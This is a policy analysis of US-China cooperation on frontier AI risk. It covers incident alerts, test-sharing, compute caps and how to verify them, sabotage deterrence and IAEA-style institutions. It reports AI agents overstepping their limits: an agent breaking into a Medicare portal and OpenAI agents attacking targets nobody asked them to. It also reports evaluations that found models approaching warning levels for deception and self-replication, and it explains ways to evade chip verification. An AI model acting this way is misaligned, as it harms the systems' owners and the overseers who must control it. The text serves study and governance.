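Suppose, for illustration, that sending an alert would do 2 units of damage to Washington's reputation, and that being exposed after staying silent would do 10. If the chance of exposure is p, silence does 10p units of damage on average, which is less than 2 when p is below 20%. A government that thought only of its own reputation would therefore keep quiet about incidents with less than a 20% chance of coming out. If both governments had promised not to publish alerts or treat them as confessions, and this reduced the damage from an alert to 1 unit, the threshold would fall to 10%.

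If an alert would prevent harm to patients that Washington counts as h, Washington loses 10p + h by staying silent. If h is more than 2, sending the alert is better even if nobody would ever find out. Governments may care less about harm in a rival country, so an agreement probably works best for incidents that could spread back to the country sending the alert.

China would also reveal something by replying. If it said that the hospital had already removed the agent, Washington would learn how good the hospital's defences were. China could instead confirm receipt, ask any urgent technical questions and say later whether the hospital was safe.

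If Washington waited until it was certain, the hospital might go without a warning during the days when it would help most. But the company's first account may be wrong, as early accounts often are, and a correction could look like a change of story. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that a first alert is provisional and setting a time for the next one.

### A standing dialogue and the naval precedent

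Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body for IAPS that would do more than pass on alerts. Its officials would:

- develop common definitions of AI risks and incidents
- share information regularly about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- set up procedures for alerts
- meet after an incident to review what had happened.

A coordinating group would supervise several subgroups, with technical officials and people from industry and cybersecurity. The two governments would introduce the subgroups in phases. The dialogue would cover both military and civilian subjects, unlike the incident channel that Elmgren and Koh describe, but existing defence talks would deal with AI in physical weapons and vehicles.

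The model for such talks is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the United States and China signed in January 1998. Under the agreement, officers from both countries meet to discuss how to avoid accidents between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two governments can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in talking.

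The MMCA has lasted more than 25 years, but it has not worked steadily. It did not prevent the Hainan collision in 2001, which killed a Chinese pilot, though the two sides used it to hold a special meeting on the collision that September. Chinese officers did not attend a meeting in December 2020, and China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed in April 2024.

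The meetings also did not end dangerous encounters. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. These figures show that a long-established dialogue could not keep conduct safe when relations deteriorated. They do not prove that meetings had no effect, because the talks were suspended for part of that time.

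American doubts also draw on a 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye saw fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, but the decline began in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. An incident channel would require less of China than that agreement did, because China would not have to give up anything it wanted, so the channel could be useful even if the sceptics are right about larger promises. It would be much less useful if China suspended it in a crisis, when both sides would need it most.

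Elmgren and Koh worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think this is less likely if both governments fear AI incidents about equally. They see some signs of such fear in Beijing. China's national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of technology escaping control.

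### What the two sides could share about testing

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Some of this information is far safer to share than the rest, because a tester's full methods can contain dangerous knowledge or help a rival improve its own models.

| What to share | What the partner gains | What to hold back |
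|---|---|---|
| Test conditions, such as the number of attempts | Results that both sides can compare | Methods that bring out a model's full ability |
| Scoring rules and danger thresholds | An idea of what would worry the other side | Detailed test material on weapons |
| Harmless practice tasks | A check that both laboratories measure the same thing | The private tasks used for real assessments |
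| Summary results | A rough picture of the risk | Weights and full records of the model's attempts |

Even the number of attempts can change a test's result. Kimi K3 finished AISI's simulated attack once in ten attempts. A laboratory testing a model with that success rate would probably see no success in five attempts, but would almost certainly see at least one in 50. Unless two governments agree on the number of attempts, they could honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is dangerous.

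The United States and China could begin by testing the same open-weight model separately and comparing their scores. Any difference would have to come from their methods, and they could look for its cause without seeing each other's secret models. They might then exchange summaries of tests on their own models. Americans could repeat the tests on open-weight Chinese models, but the Chinese would have to take most American results on trust.

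The two governments also have different powers over developers. China requires security assessments before release. CAISI tests American models before release under agreements with the companies, so the US government can only promise to share what those companies are willing to provide. The Caixin article argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before release.

### Joint tests by government institutes

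Friendly governments already test models together through an international network of AI safety institutes, which China has not joined. In one exercise, Singapore's institute led participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain in testing two open-weight models. They wanted to know whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages.

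The participants tried more than 6,000 newly translated requests in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI judge was more reliable in some cases than in others, so relying on its scores alone could have misled the testers. The participants found that literal translations missed cultural differences and that human reviewers needed clearer instructions. These lessons concern testing methods and give little help to anyone building a stronger model.

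China could take part in an exercise like this without seeing any American secrets. It would also bring knowledge that others need, since native speakers can better judge a model's answers in Chinese. But a multilingual test of ordinary safeguards would reveal little about the dangers that most worry the US government, such as skilled cyberattacks. To study those together, the institutes would have to share more sensitive material, and the United States and China trust each other far less than the existing members do.

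### Chinese evaluations of frontier risks

Chinese researchers also study extreme risks. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, evaluated 18 models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. It used "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for risks that should stop a model's development or release.

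No model crossed a red line. Most reached the yellow line for persuasion, and some models designed to reason step by step reached it for deception or self-replication. None reached it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical dangers.

The results on cyberattacks are out of date, since models completed AISI's whole simulated attack in 2026. The list of risks is less dated. It overlaps heavily with the risks Bessent wants to discuss, which counts against the view that Chinese experts regard loss of control as an American invention. The list doesn't show that the Chinese government would act on a bad result, because the laboratory sets its own thresholds and does not regulate other developers.

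The second edition of China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, also discusses the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control. Chinese officials could use its terms to discuss these risks with Americans without having to adopt American definitions.

### Unofficial "Track Two" meetings

Scholars, former officials and company researchers also hold what diplomats call Track Two talks, in which they do not formally represent their governments. They can discuss an idea before any government has to accept or reject it, and keep in touch when official talks stop.

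The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held meetings on AI and national security since 2019. In 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, months before the official talks there. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

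It is hard to tell how much these meetings influence governments. The scientists' red lines are not binding, and officials in both countries had their own reasons to discuss control of nuclear weapons. Participants may also be unrepresentative, since people who distrust the other country are less likely to attend. In China, experts at leading universities often advise the government, so their private views may reach officials but may also reflect official instructions.

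Track Two groups could help most by preparing details that busy negotiators have neglected. They could draft a form for incident alerts and practise using it on invented cases like the hospital one. They could also write the scenarios that Liao thinks are missing, showing step by step how a mistaken AI recommendation might lead a commander into a war.

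## Agreed limits on frontier models and how compliance could be checked

Neither the United States nor China has promised the other to hold back a model. Researchers and AI executives have proposed limits that would require this, and some have worked out how rivals could check compliance. Other writers expect states to restrain each other without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

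### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, a much narrower meaning than the Trump administration gives the term. They fear that people could lose control of such AI and that it could cause human extinction.

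The treaty would:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP
- ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or others of equal power, outside monitored sites
- restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to check.

This cap is far below today's frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute and training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

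They acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful advances, end the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They accept that governments are not ready to sign it, and suggest introducing it in stages. But they do not think the United States could achieve much by stopping alone, and estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months.

### A ban on stated capabilities

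A government could instead ban models that can do certain things, however much compute they took to train. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

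A capability ban addresses the danger more directly than a compute cap. But developers usually learn what a model can do only after training it, so they could break the ban without knowing it. The statement also sets no test for superintelligence and does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. A treaty would need both a test and a decision-maker, and rival governments would have strong reasons to disagree about a borderline result.

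### Mandatory tests

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the US government require tests of frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to go further than President Trump's order that month, which set up a voluntary scheme. Under the framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would also publish regular reports on their models' risks and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

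This is a proposal for American law, but it could become an international agreement if other governments promised to impose the same tests at home. China already requires security assessments before release, so it would have less to change than under a compute cap.

Tests before release miss models that developers use only internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. An agreement could cover such models by requiring developers to stop at set points during training, test the unfinished model, and continue only if it passed. That would be harder for a foreign government to check, because the government would have to know when each training run began and how far it had got.

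### A coordinated slowdown

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the 1,134 original signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatories later passed 1,200.

The letter states that the world lacks the tools to control the speed of progress at the frontier, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. This is less than some headlines suggested. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. People with quite different views could therefore sign the letter, including some who might oppose any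 particular limit.

In September, Amodei (2026) made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. First, companies were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than their ability to control the results. Second, in the July attack on Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's agents pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

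His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can watch training as well as test finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

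Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are good enough for researchers to learn what goes wrong by studying them.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a complete pause neither possible nor desirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* does not specify how much progress would be too much, and a treaty would need a number. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests one way to set it, by controlling when developers may build models above a specified level of capability. A slowdown would then become a series of temporary capability bans, with the same measurement problems.

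Some researchers doubt that a slowdown is needed. When Anthropic warned that AI could soon improve itself, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, replied that the big companies were joining a "hype train". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also quotes a critic who thinks AI-written code shows only that the technology is helpful. Anthropic also has commercial interests at stake. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the September essay, and a slowdown could protect a leading company from competitors. But the companies' own incidents support the concern about control, even if AI is not close to improving itself.

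Amodei wants a slowdown without losing the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would maintain chip controls and strengthen measures against distillation. This is the most important detail for relations with China, because China would be asked to slow down while remaining behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

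### What inspectors would have to check

These limits require different evidence. To check a compute cap, a foreign government has to know where the chips are and how they are being used. To check a capability ban or mandatory tests, it has to know that the developer tested the right model and reported the results honestly. To check a slowdown, it may need to know all of this and how the developer uses AI in its own research.

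*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, examines three goals: finding AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and proving that a test of a model is genuine. It aims for checks that would make a secret, banned training run take at least 100 times as long. The table compares the main checks on chips. Its readiness estimates come largely from that study and date from November 2024.

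| Check | What it measures | Who sees it | Where it fails | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | Number, owners and location of chips | A regulator, and any government given access | Undeclared or smuggled chips | Possible within a year, but no international register exists |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Foreign inspectors | Secret sites; presence does not reveal use | Technically possible now, but needs political consent |
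| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Whoever runs the receiving servers | A stolen key lets another device impersonate the chip | Basic methods exist; versions secure against states were at least two years away |
| Limits on data links | How much data can enter or leave a group of chips | Inspectors who check the equipment | Training methods that need less communication | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
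| Secure processors beside chips | What work a chip does and which chips it communicates with | Ideally, inspectors see only whether it complies | Tampering or a hidden backdoor | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |

#### Finding the chips

Under a system of declarations, each country would first list its AI data centres and the chips in them. Owners would update the register whenever they sold or moved a chip. Inspectors would visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips, and could install cameras to check that nobody removed any between visits. Nuclear treaties provide precedents for this kind of monitoring.

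New chips would be easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a data centre. But companies already own millions of chips that no central body has tracked. The US rule of November 2026 requires some suppliers to report shipments, which gives Washington a partial record but does not let Beijing check American chips.

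Searching for secret data centres is a poor substitute for counting chips, because AI chips are hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance. Scher and Thiergart think searches might find a site with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rely on searches to find smaller sites.

A chip could also report its own location. A server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

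This would reveal less than an inspection. But a state that extracted the key could leave a decoy in the declared place and use the real chip elsewhere. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. The software could help an honest company find stolen chips, but would be much less useful against a government that controls the building and wants to deceive the server.

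#### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, a data centre's operator can tell them how it has used the chips. Inspectors can then repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. To do this without learning trade secrets, they need a computing centre that both sides trust, and none exists. They could instead look at signs such as power use, but a state could try to disguise training as ordinary work.

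Limiting the connections between chips seems more promising. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates to its weights, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow only a slow connection to the outside. That group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a much larger training run.

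The most ambitious method adds a secure processor to each chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and report to inspectors only whether the two matched. A case around both would disable the chip if anyone tried to open it. Engineers could fit this equipment to existing chips, so countries would not have to replace them first. The hardest part is building a processor that neither Washington nor Beijing suspects the other of secretly altering.

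#### Checking a model test

If one government asks another for test results, it needs to know that the developer has not substituted a weaker model. Testing the model in a protected area of a chip can help, because the chip runs only programs that both the developer and the evaluator have approved. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions, and neither sees what the other has supplied. They then confirm that the deployed version uses the same weights.

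Some Nvidia chips already have protected areas of this kind, but these may not withstand an attack by a capable state. The technology can prove which model was tested, but not that the evaluator knew how to bring out the model's full ability.

All these methods would work better alongside interviews and protection for whistleblowers, because a secret training run needs engineers and one of them may reveal it. Engineers are least likely to do so where informing a foreign inspector would mean prison, so this safeguard would not protect both countries equally.

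### A worked example

Suppose each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Dividing a training run's compute by this daily figure gives the number of chip-days it needs, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. The table assumes that the run lasts 90 days and that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-days | Chips for 90 days | Power |
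|---|---|---|---|---|
| At MIRI's proposed cap | 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 320 | 0.5 MW |
| Kimi K2.5 (estimate) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 168,000 | 1,900 | 2.8 MW |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 608,000 | 6,800 | 10 MW |
| Grok 4 (speculative estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 14.5 million | 160,000 | 240 MW |

The largest training run needs roughly the output of a small power station for three months. A rival could probably find the site, and would have a good chance of noticing if its owner had not declared it. The smallest run fits in a few rooms and uses about as much power as a large office building, so satellite pictures and electricity records would be of little use for finding it.

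The register would have to be very accurate even for the largest run. Stanford HAI estimates that 1% of the world's AI computing power is equal to 171,000 H100s. If owners left that much out of the register, the unregistered chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 85 days. They would still have to work together, so they would need to be at one large site or at smaller sites with very good connections between them.

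The example also shows why MIRI would allow only 16 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips could carry out 10²² operations in 18 days, but would take about five years to reach 10²⁴. However, 20 groups of 16 could reach it in 90 days if they could train one model together over the internet. Methods for doing this are improving, so a limit on the size of each group may become less effective.

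Inspectors would also have to add up small gaps from month to month. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips provides 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If its owner accounts for only 290,000 of them, the missing 10,000 could supply about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, well below MIRI's cap. But if the same gap appeared for three months, the owner could have trained one model slightly above the cap.

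### Ways around a compute cap

A cap on training compute works only as long as building a dangerous model takes a lot of it. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 with perhaps a hundredth of the compute, so a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped only Grok 4. As methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, bringing it closer to the size of runs that are too small for inspectors to detect.

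MIRI would slow this by restricting research on better training methods. This restriction is probably the treaty's hardest term to enforce, because researchers can develop an idea with a few chips and a notebook, and inspectors could learn of it only through interviews or informants.

Distillation weakens a cap further because the student model benefits from compute that somebody else used. The Shanghai project that distilled OpenAI's o1 used 10,750 examples. Suppose each contained 5,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and the student had 70 billion parameters. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the material would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one chip could do in about 16 hours. The student would still need its original training, but the extra training would be almost impossible to detect. A treaty could count the teacher's compute towards the student's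 total, but inspectors would need evidence of where the training material came from.

Post-training is also hard to monitor. At this stage a model often generates many answers, and the developer uses the best ones to improve it. Much of this looks like ordinary use, so limits on connections between chips may not prevent it. An agreement that counted only pretraining could miss more than half of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to use in late 2026, according to an estimate Qian cites. MIRI's proposal counts all training compute, but that total would be hard to verify.

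A finished model can also do more if its user lets it reason for longer or try again. A cap on training does not limit these gains.

A compute cap could therefore slow the race to build the largest models, and rivals could check it reasonably well if they gave inspectors enough access. It would be much less reliable for preventing anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability. To do that, negotiators would have to combine the cap with tests of models and accept the extra access that tests require.

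### Threatening sabotage instead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states may restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed the AI data company Scale AI. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it believes the project would let the rival dominate it. If every leading state expects this, none has much reason to seek dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

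The sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference in a training run. If that failed, a state could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling, and eventually bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading powers are already in this position. They want to make it more stable by having states explain how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection.

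The threat of sabotage deters a state from seeking dominance only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the state and a sabotaged project leaves it 20 worse off. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, the project's expected value is 100(1 − s) − 20s, or 100 − 120s, so the state is better off not trying only if s is above about 83%. A rival that notices 90% of such projects and can stop 90% of those it notices succeeds 81% of the time, which is slightly too low to deter the state. With two independent chances to sabotage the same project, the rival would succeed about 96% of the time.

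In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and states threaten to retaliate after it. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage its rival before the rival succeeds, and it may not know how close the rival is or whether the sabotage will work. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubted that the threat of sabotage would bring stability. A state that expected an attack could also protect its data centres or spread the work across them.

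In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja accepted that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence but argued that it can work without perfect information. They said that large AI projects are hard to hide and that the threat of sabotage can worry a state even if it isn't certain the sabotage would succeed. They also argued that states would consider sabotage anyway if they feared for their survival, so it is better to make their reactions predictable.

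This last point is the strongest part of the reply, but it shows only that the threat exists, not that it would keep the peace. Under MAIM, a government has to judge a rival's progress under pressure, and a misjudgment could start a war. The government might also mistake an intrusion by a runaway agent for the start of a sabotage campaign. In the worked example, the largest training run is a clear target for a rival, but the smallest is almost impossible to find or attack, so deterrence misses small runs in much the same way as a compute cap does.

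The two approaches also overlap. MIRI's treaty would allow its members to disrupt a project to build superintelligence if sanctions and other pressure failed. Unlike in the other approach, the members would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden and how to look for it.

### What Trump and Xi have said about limits

Before Xi's visit to the White House in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed new restrictions. At the White House, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI was always under human control.

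Trump was clearer two days later, when he said of calls to slow down, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News. He estimated the lead at one to two years and said he did not want to open American AI up to China. Most independent estimates put the gap at four to nine months, but a president who believes the lead is larger will think he has more to lose from an agreement.

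In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In a Fox News interview published the same day, he said he and Xi both favoured moderate regulation for safety reasons and wanted to work together on sensible rules. The Chinese embassy in Washington called for closer coordination to keep the technology under human control, according to Reuters.

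Trump's two statements are consistent if he objects to rules made by a global body but would accept a few agreed with Xi. He may also have been speaking to different audiences. He named no rule he would accept, so the interview is weak evidence that he has changed his mind about limits on American models.

Xi's position sounds more favourable to limits but is just as vague. Any of the proposals above could be described as keeping AI under human control, and so could a system with no foreign checks. China has not said publicly that it would accept a cap, or inspectors in its data centres.

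Chatham House, a British think tank, argued before the autumn summits that enforceable agreements were "politically untenable" for both the United States and China. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has no reason to bind itself to other states. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods.

The argument about China is strongest against tests of secret models and weaker against a register of chips, which reveals nothing about the weights. The argument about the United States overlooks that domestic rules do not slow Chinese developers, which is a reason to seek an agreement. Amodei's concern about losing the American lead depends on the same point. But it is a reason for an agreement only if a government already wants to slow down.

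The United States and China would also want different limits. A common cap on training compute would restrict the United States more, because China could keep improving until it reached the same cap. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, American developers would have to stop making larger training runs, while Moonshot could use about 17 times as much compute as it did for Kimi K2.5. A common limit on the speed of development would instead preserve the American lead. The United States therefore has reason to prefer the speed limit and China the cap, and each could see the other's choice as an attempt to gain an advantage.

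Chatham House thinks that governments may agree on lasting rules only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse for them than cooperating. If so, work on verification is useful now, even without a treaty to verify. Governments could begin a register of chips within about a year of deciding to, but secure processors would take two or three years to develop and fit, which is too long to wait once a crisis has begun.

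## International agencies, shared laboratories and allied groups

If states ever agree to limit frontier models, somebody will have to keep a register of chips, send inspectors and deal with states that cheat. Some researchers want a new international agency to do this. Others want groups of countries to build frontier models together, so that members need not rely on a foreign company. China has launched its own organisation in Shanghai, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI.

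### Seven institutions compared

The table compares these institutions by who joins, who holds the weights, who may use the model, and what could happen to a member that breaks the rules.

| Institution | Who joins | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model | What a rule-breaker could face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency for AI (proposed) | Probably US allies first, without China | Developers, as now | Developers' customers, as now | A bad report, and loss of chips if a chip treaty backs the agency |
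| Treaty on advanced chips (proposed) | States that make the chips, and buyers that accept the agency's standards | Developers, as now | Developers' customers, as now | No more advanced chips |
| US-led allied laboratory (proposed) | The US, democratic allies and companies | The laboratory, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states | Members, with the US first | Probably loss of later models |
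| Laboratory of mid-sized powers (proposed) | Countries with strong AI research, but not the US or China | Founders would decide | Members, on terms the founders set | Founders would decide |
| Guaranteed access (proposed) | A supplier state and its allies | The developer, and perhaps a secure site in the allied country | Users named in the agreement | Supplier: compensation claims. Ally: loss of access |
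| World AI Cooperation Organization (signed July 2026) | 38 signatories by November 2026, including China and Russia | Developers, as now | No shared model | No penalty among its main stated functions |
| UN panel and dialogue (created 2025) | Independent experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Developers, as now | No shared model | None |

Existing institutions leave developers in full control of their frontier models, and every institution that would change who controls a model is still only a proposal.

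### The nuclear institutions and their AI counterparts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons and forbids members to export nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA checks.

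In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which dates from 2024, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes counterparts to both. His plan has four parts, which he expects to take years or decades:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Each government requires companies to report large training runs in advance. Later it could demand a risk assessment before a run, audit data centres, and block the release of a model that fails independent tests.
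2. **An International AI Agency.** It would set common standards for these national rules, check that states apply them, and help members to use AI. Its first checks would be light, such as comparing what companies publish with what they promised.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.
4. **A US-led partnership with allies and companies.** It would train frontier models at jointly funded data centres.

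The plan depends on restricting access to chips. A company that ignored its government's rules could not get enough chips for a frontier training run, and neither could a country that offered such companies an unregulated haven.

#### Where the comparison holds

Enriching uranium and training a frontier model both take large, expensive plants and equipment that few companies can make. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip, so a treaty could control these chips without affecting ordinary computers.

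#### Where it fails

The comparison is much weaker once training has finished. An inspector can detect a theft of uranium by weighing the remaining stock, but no stocktaking would reveal the theft of a model's weights, because copying the file leaves the original in place. The thief can then make more copies, so recovering one does not undo the loss. Controls on chips would still limit how many copies the thief could run at once.

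The amount of enriched uranium a bomb requires also changes little, because it depends mostly on physics, while the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made the largest data centres unnecessary.

He also answers three objections that critics made when politicians first proposed an "IAEA for AI" in 2023:

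- **States do not agree on the danger, as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957.** Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence. Tests have since shown large gains in cyber skills, and these alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, but the two governments have agreed only to talk and to exchange warnings.
- **AI is intangible software.** He replies that this is true of the finished model but not of the data centre that trains it. The reply is sound for new models and no help with weights that are already public.
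- **The IAEA itself has failed.** Most assessments, he says, consider it a success. Its record is mixed on the point that matters most here, because North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

#### Punishing a state that breaks the rules

The IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency that relied on the Council therefore could not punish either of the countries that build frontier models.

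A chip embargo needs no vote in the Council, and it could hurt quickly because a developer has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. But it would work mainly against countries that have no frontier developers. The United States and its allies control the chip supply, so an embargo against the United States is unlikely. China already faces American chip controls, so it has less to lose. Belfield suggests that China could regain access to chips by accepting verified safeguards. But he also expects the agency to start without China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. It is unclear how a country outside the agency would get a certificate from it.

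An earlier proposal, by Trager and others in 2023, would have an international body certify countries, roughly as in civil aviation, instead of inspecting individual companies and data centres. This body would see fewer secrets than an inspection agency, but it would depend more on each government's honesty about its companies.

### A US-led laboratory with allies

The partnership in Belfield's fourth part would include the United States, European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, allies share the cost, and those that contribute more get more of the technology. The F-35 programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

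Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions after consulting its partners, since it would not accept being outvoted. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

Members could send requests to the finished model over the internet, which would keep the weights in one place. Alternatively, the laboratory could send copies of the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations, and says inspectors would have to check that licence holders did not copy the model or train it to do dangerous things.

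The difference between these two arrangements is probably the most important part of the plan for an ally that remembers June 2026. If the weights stayed in the United States, Washington could still shut allies out overnight. A licensed copy would keep working, but Washington could not take it back from an ally that misused it. A power station needs new fuel regularly, so its supplier can punish misuse by stopping deliveries, but a model needs no resupply. Washington's main remaining penalty would be to withhold the next model, which would matter more as the old one fell behind.

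Belfield compares the allied project with a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. He rates it best on five, including safety and the risk of conflict, second on security and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and events since 2024 have weakened his financial argument, which was that training might soon cost more than all but a few companies could afford. By 2026 American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres without help from allied governments. The United States still needs its allies' chip factories and chipmaking machines, which give them a stronger case for joining than their money does.

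### A laboratory without the United States or China

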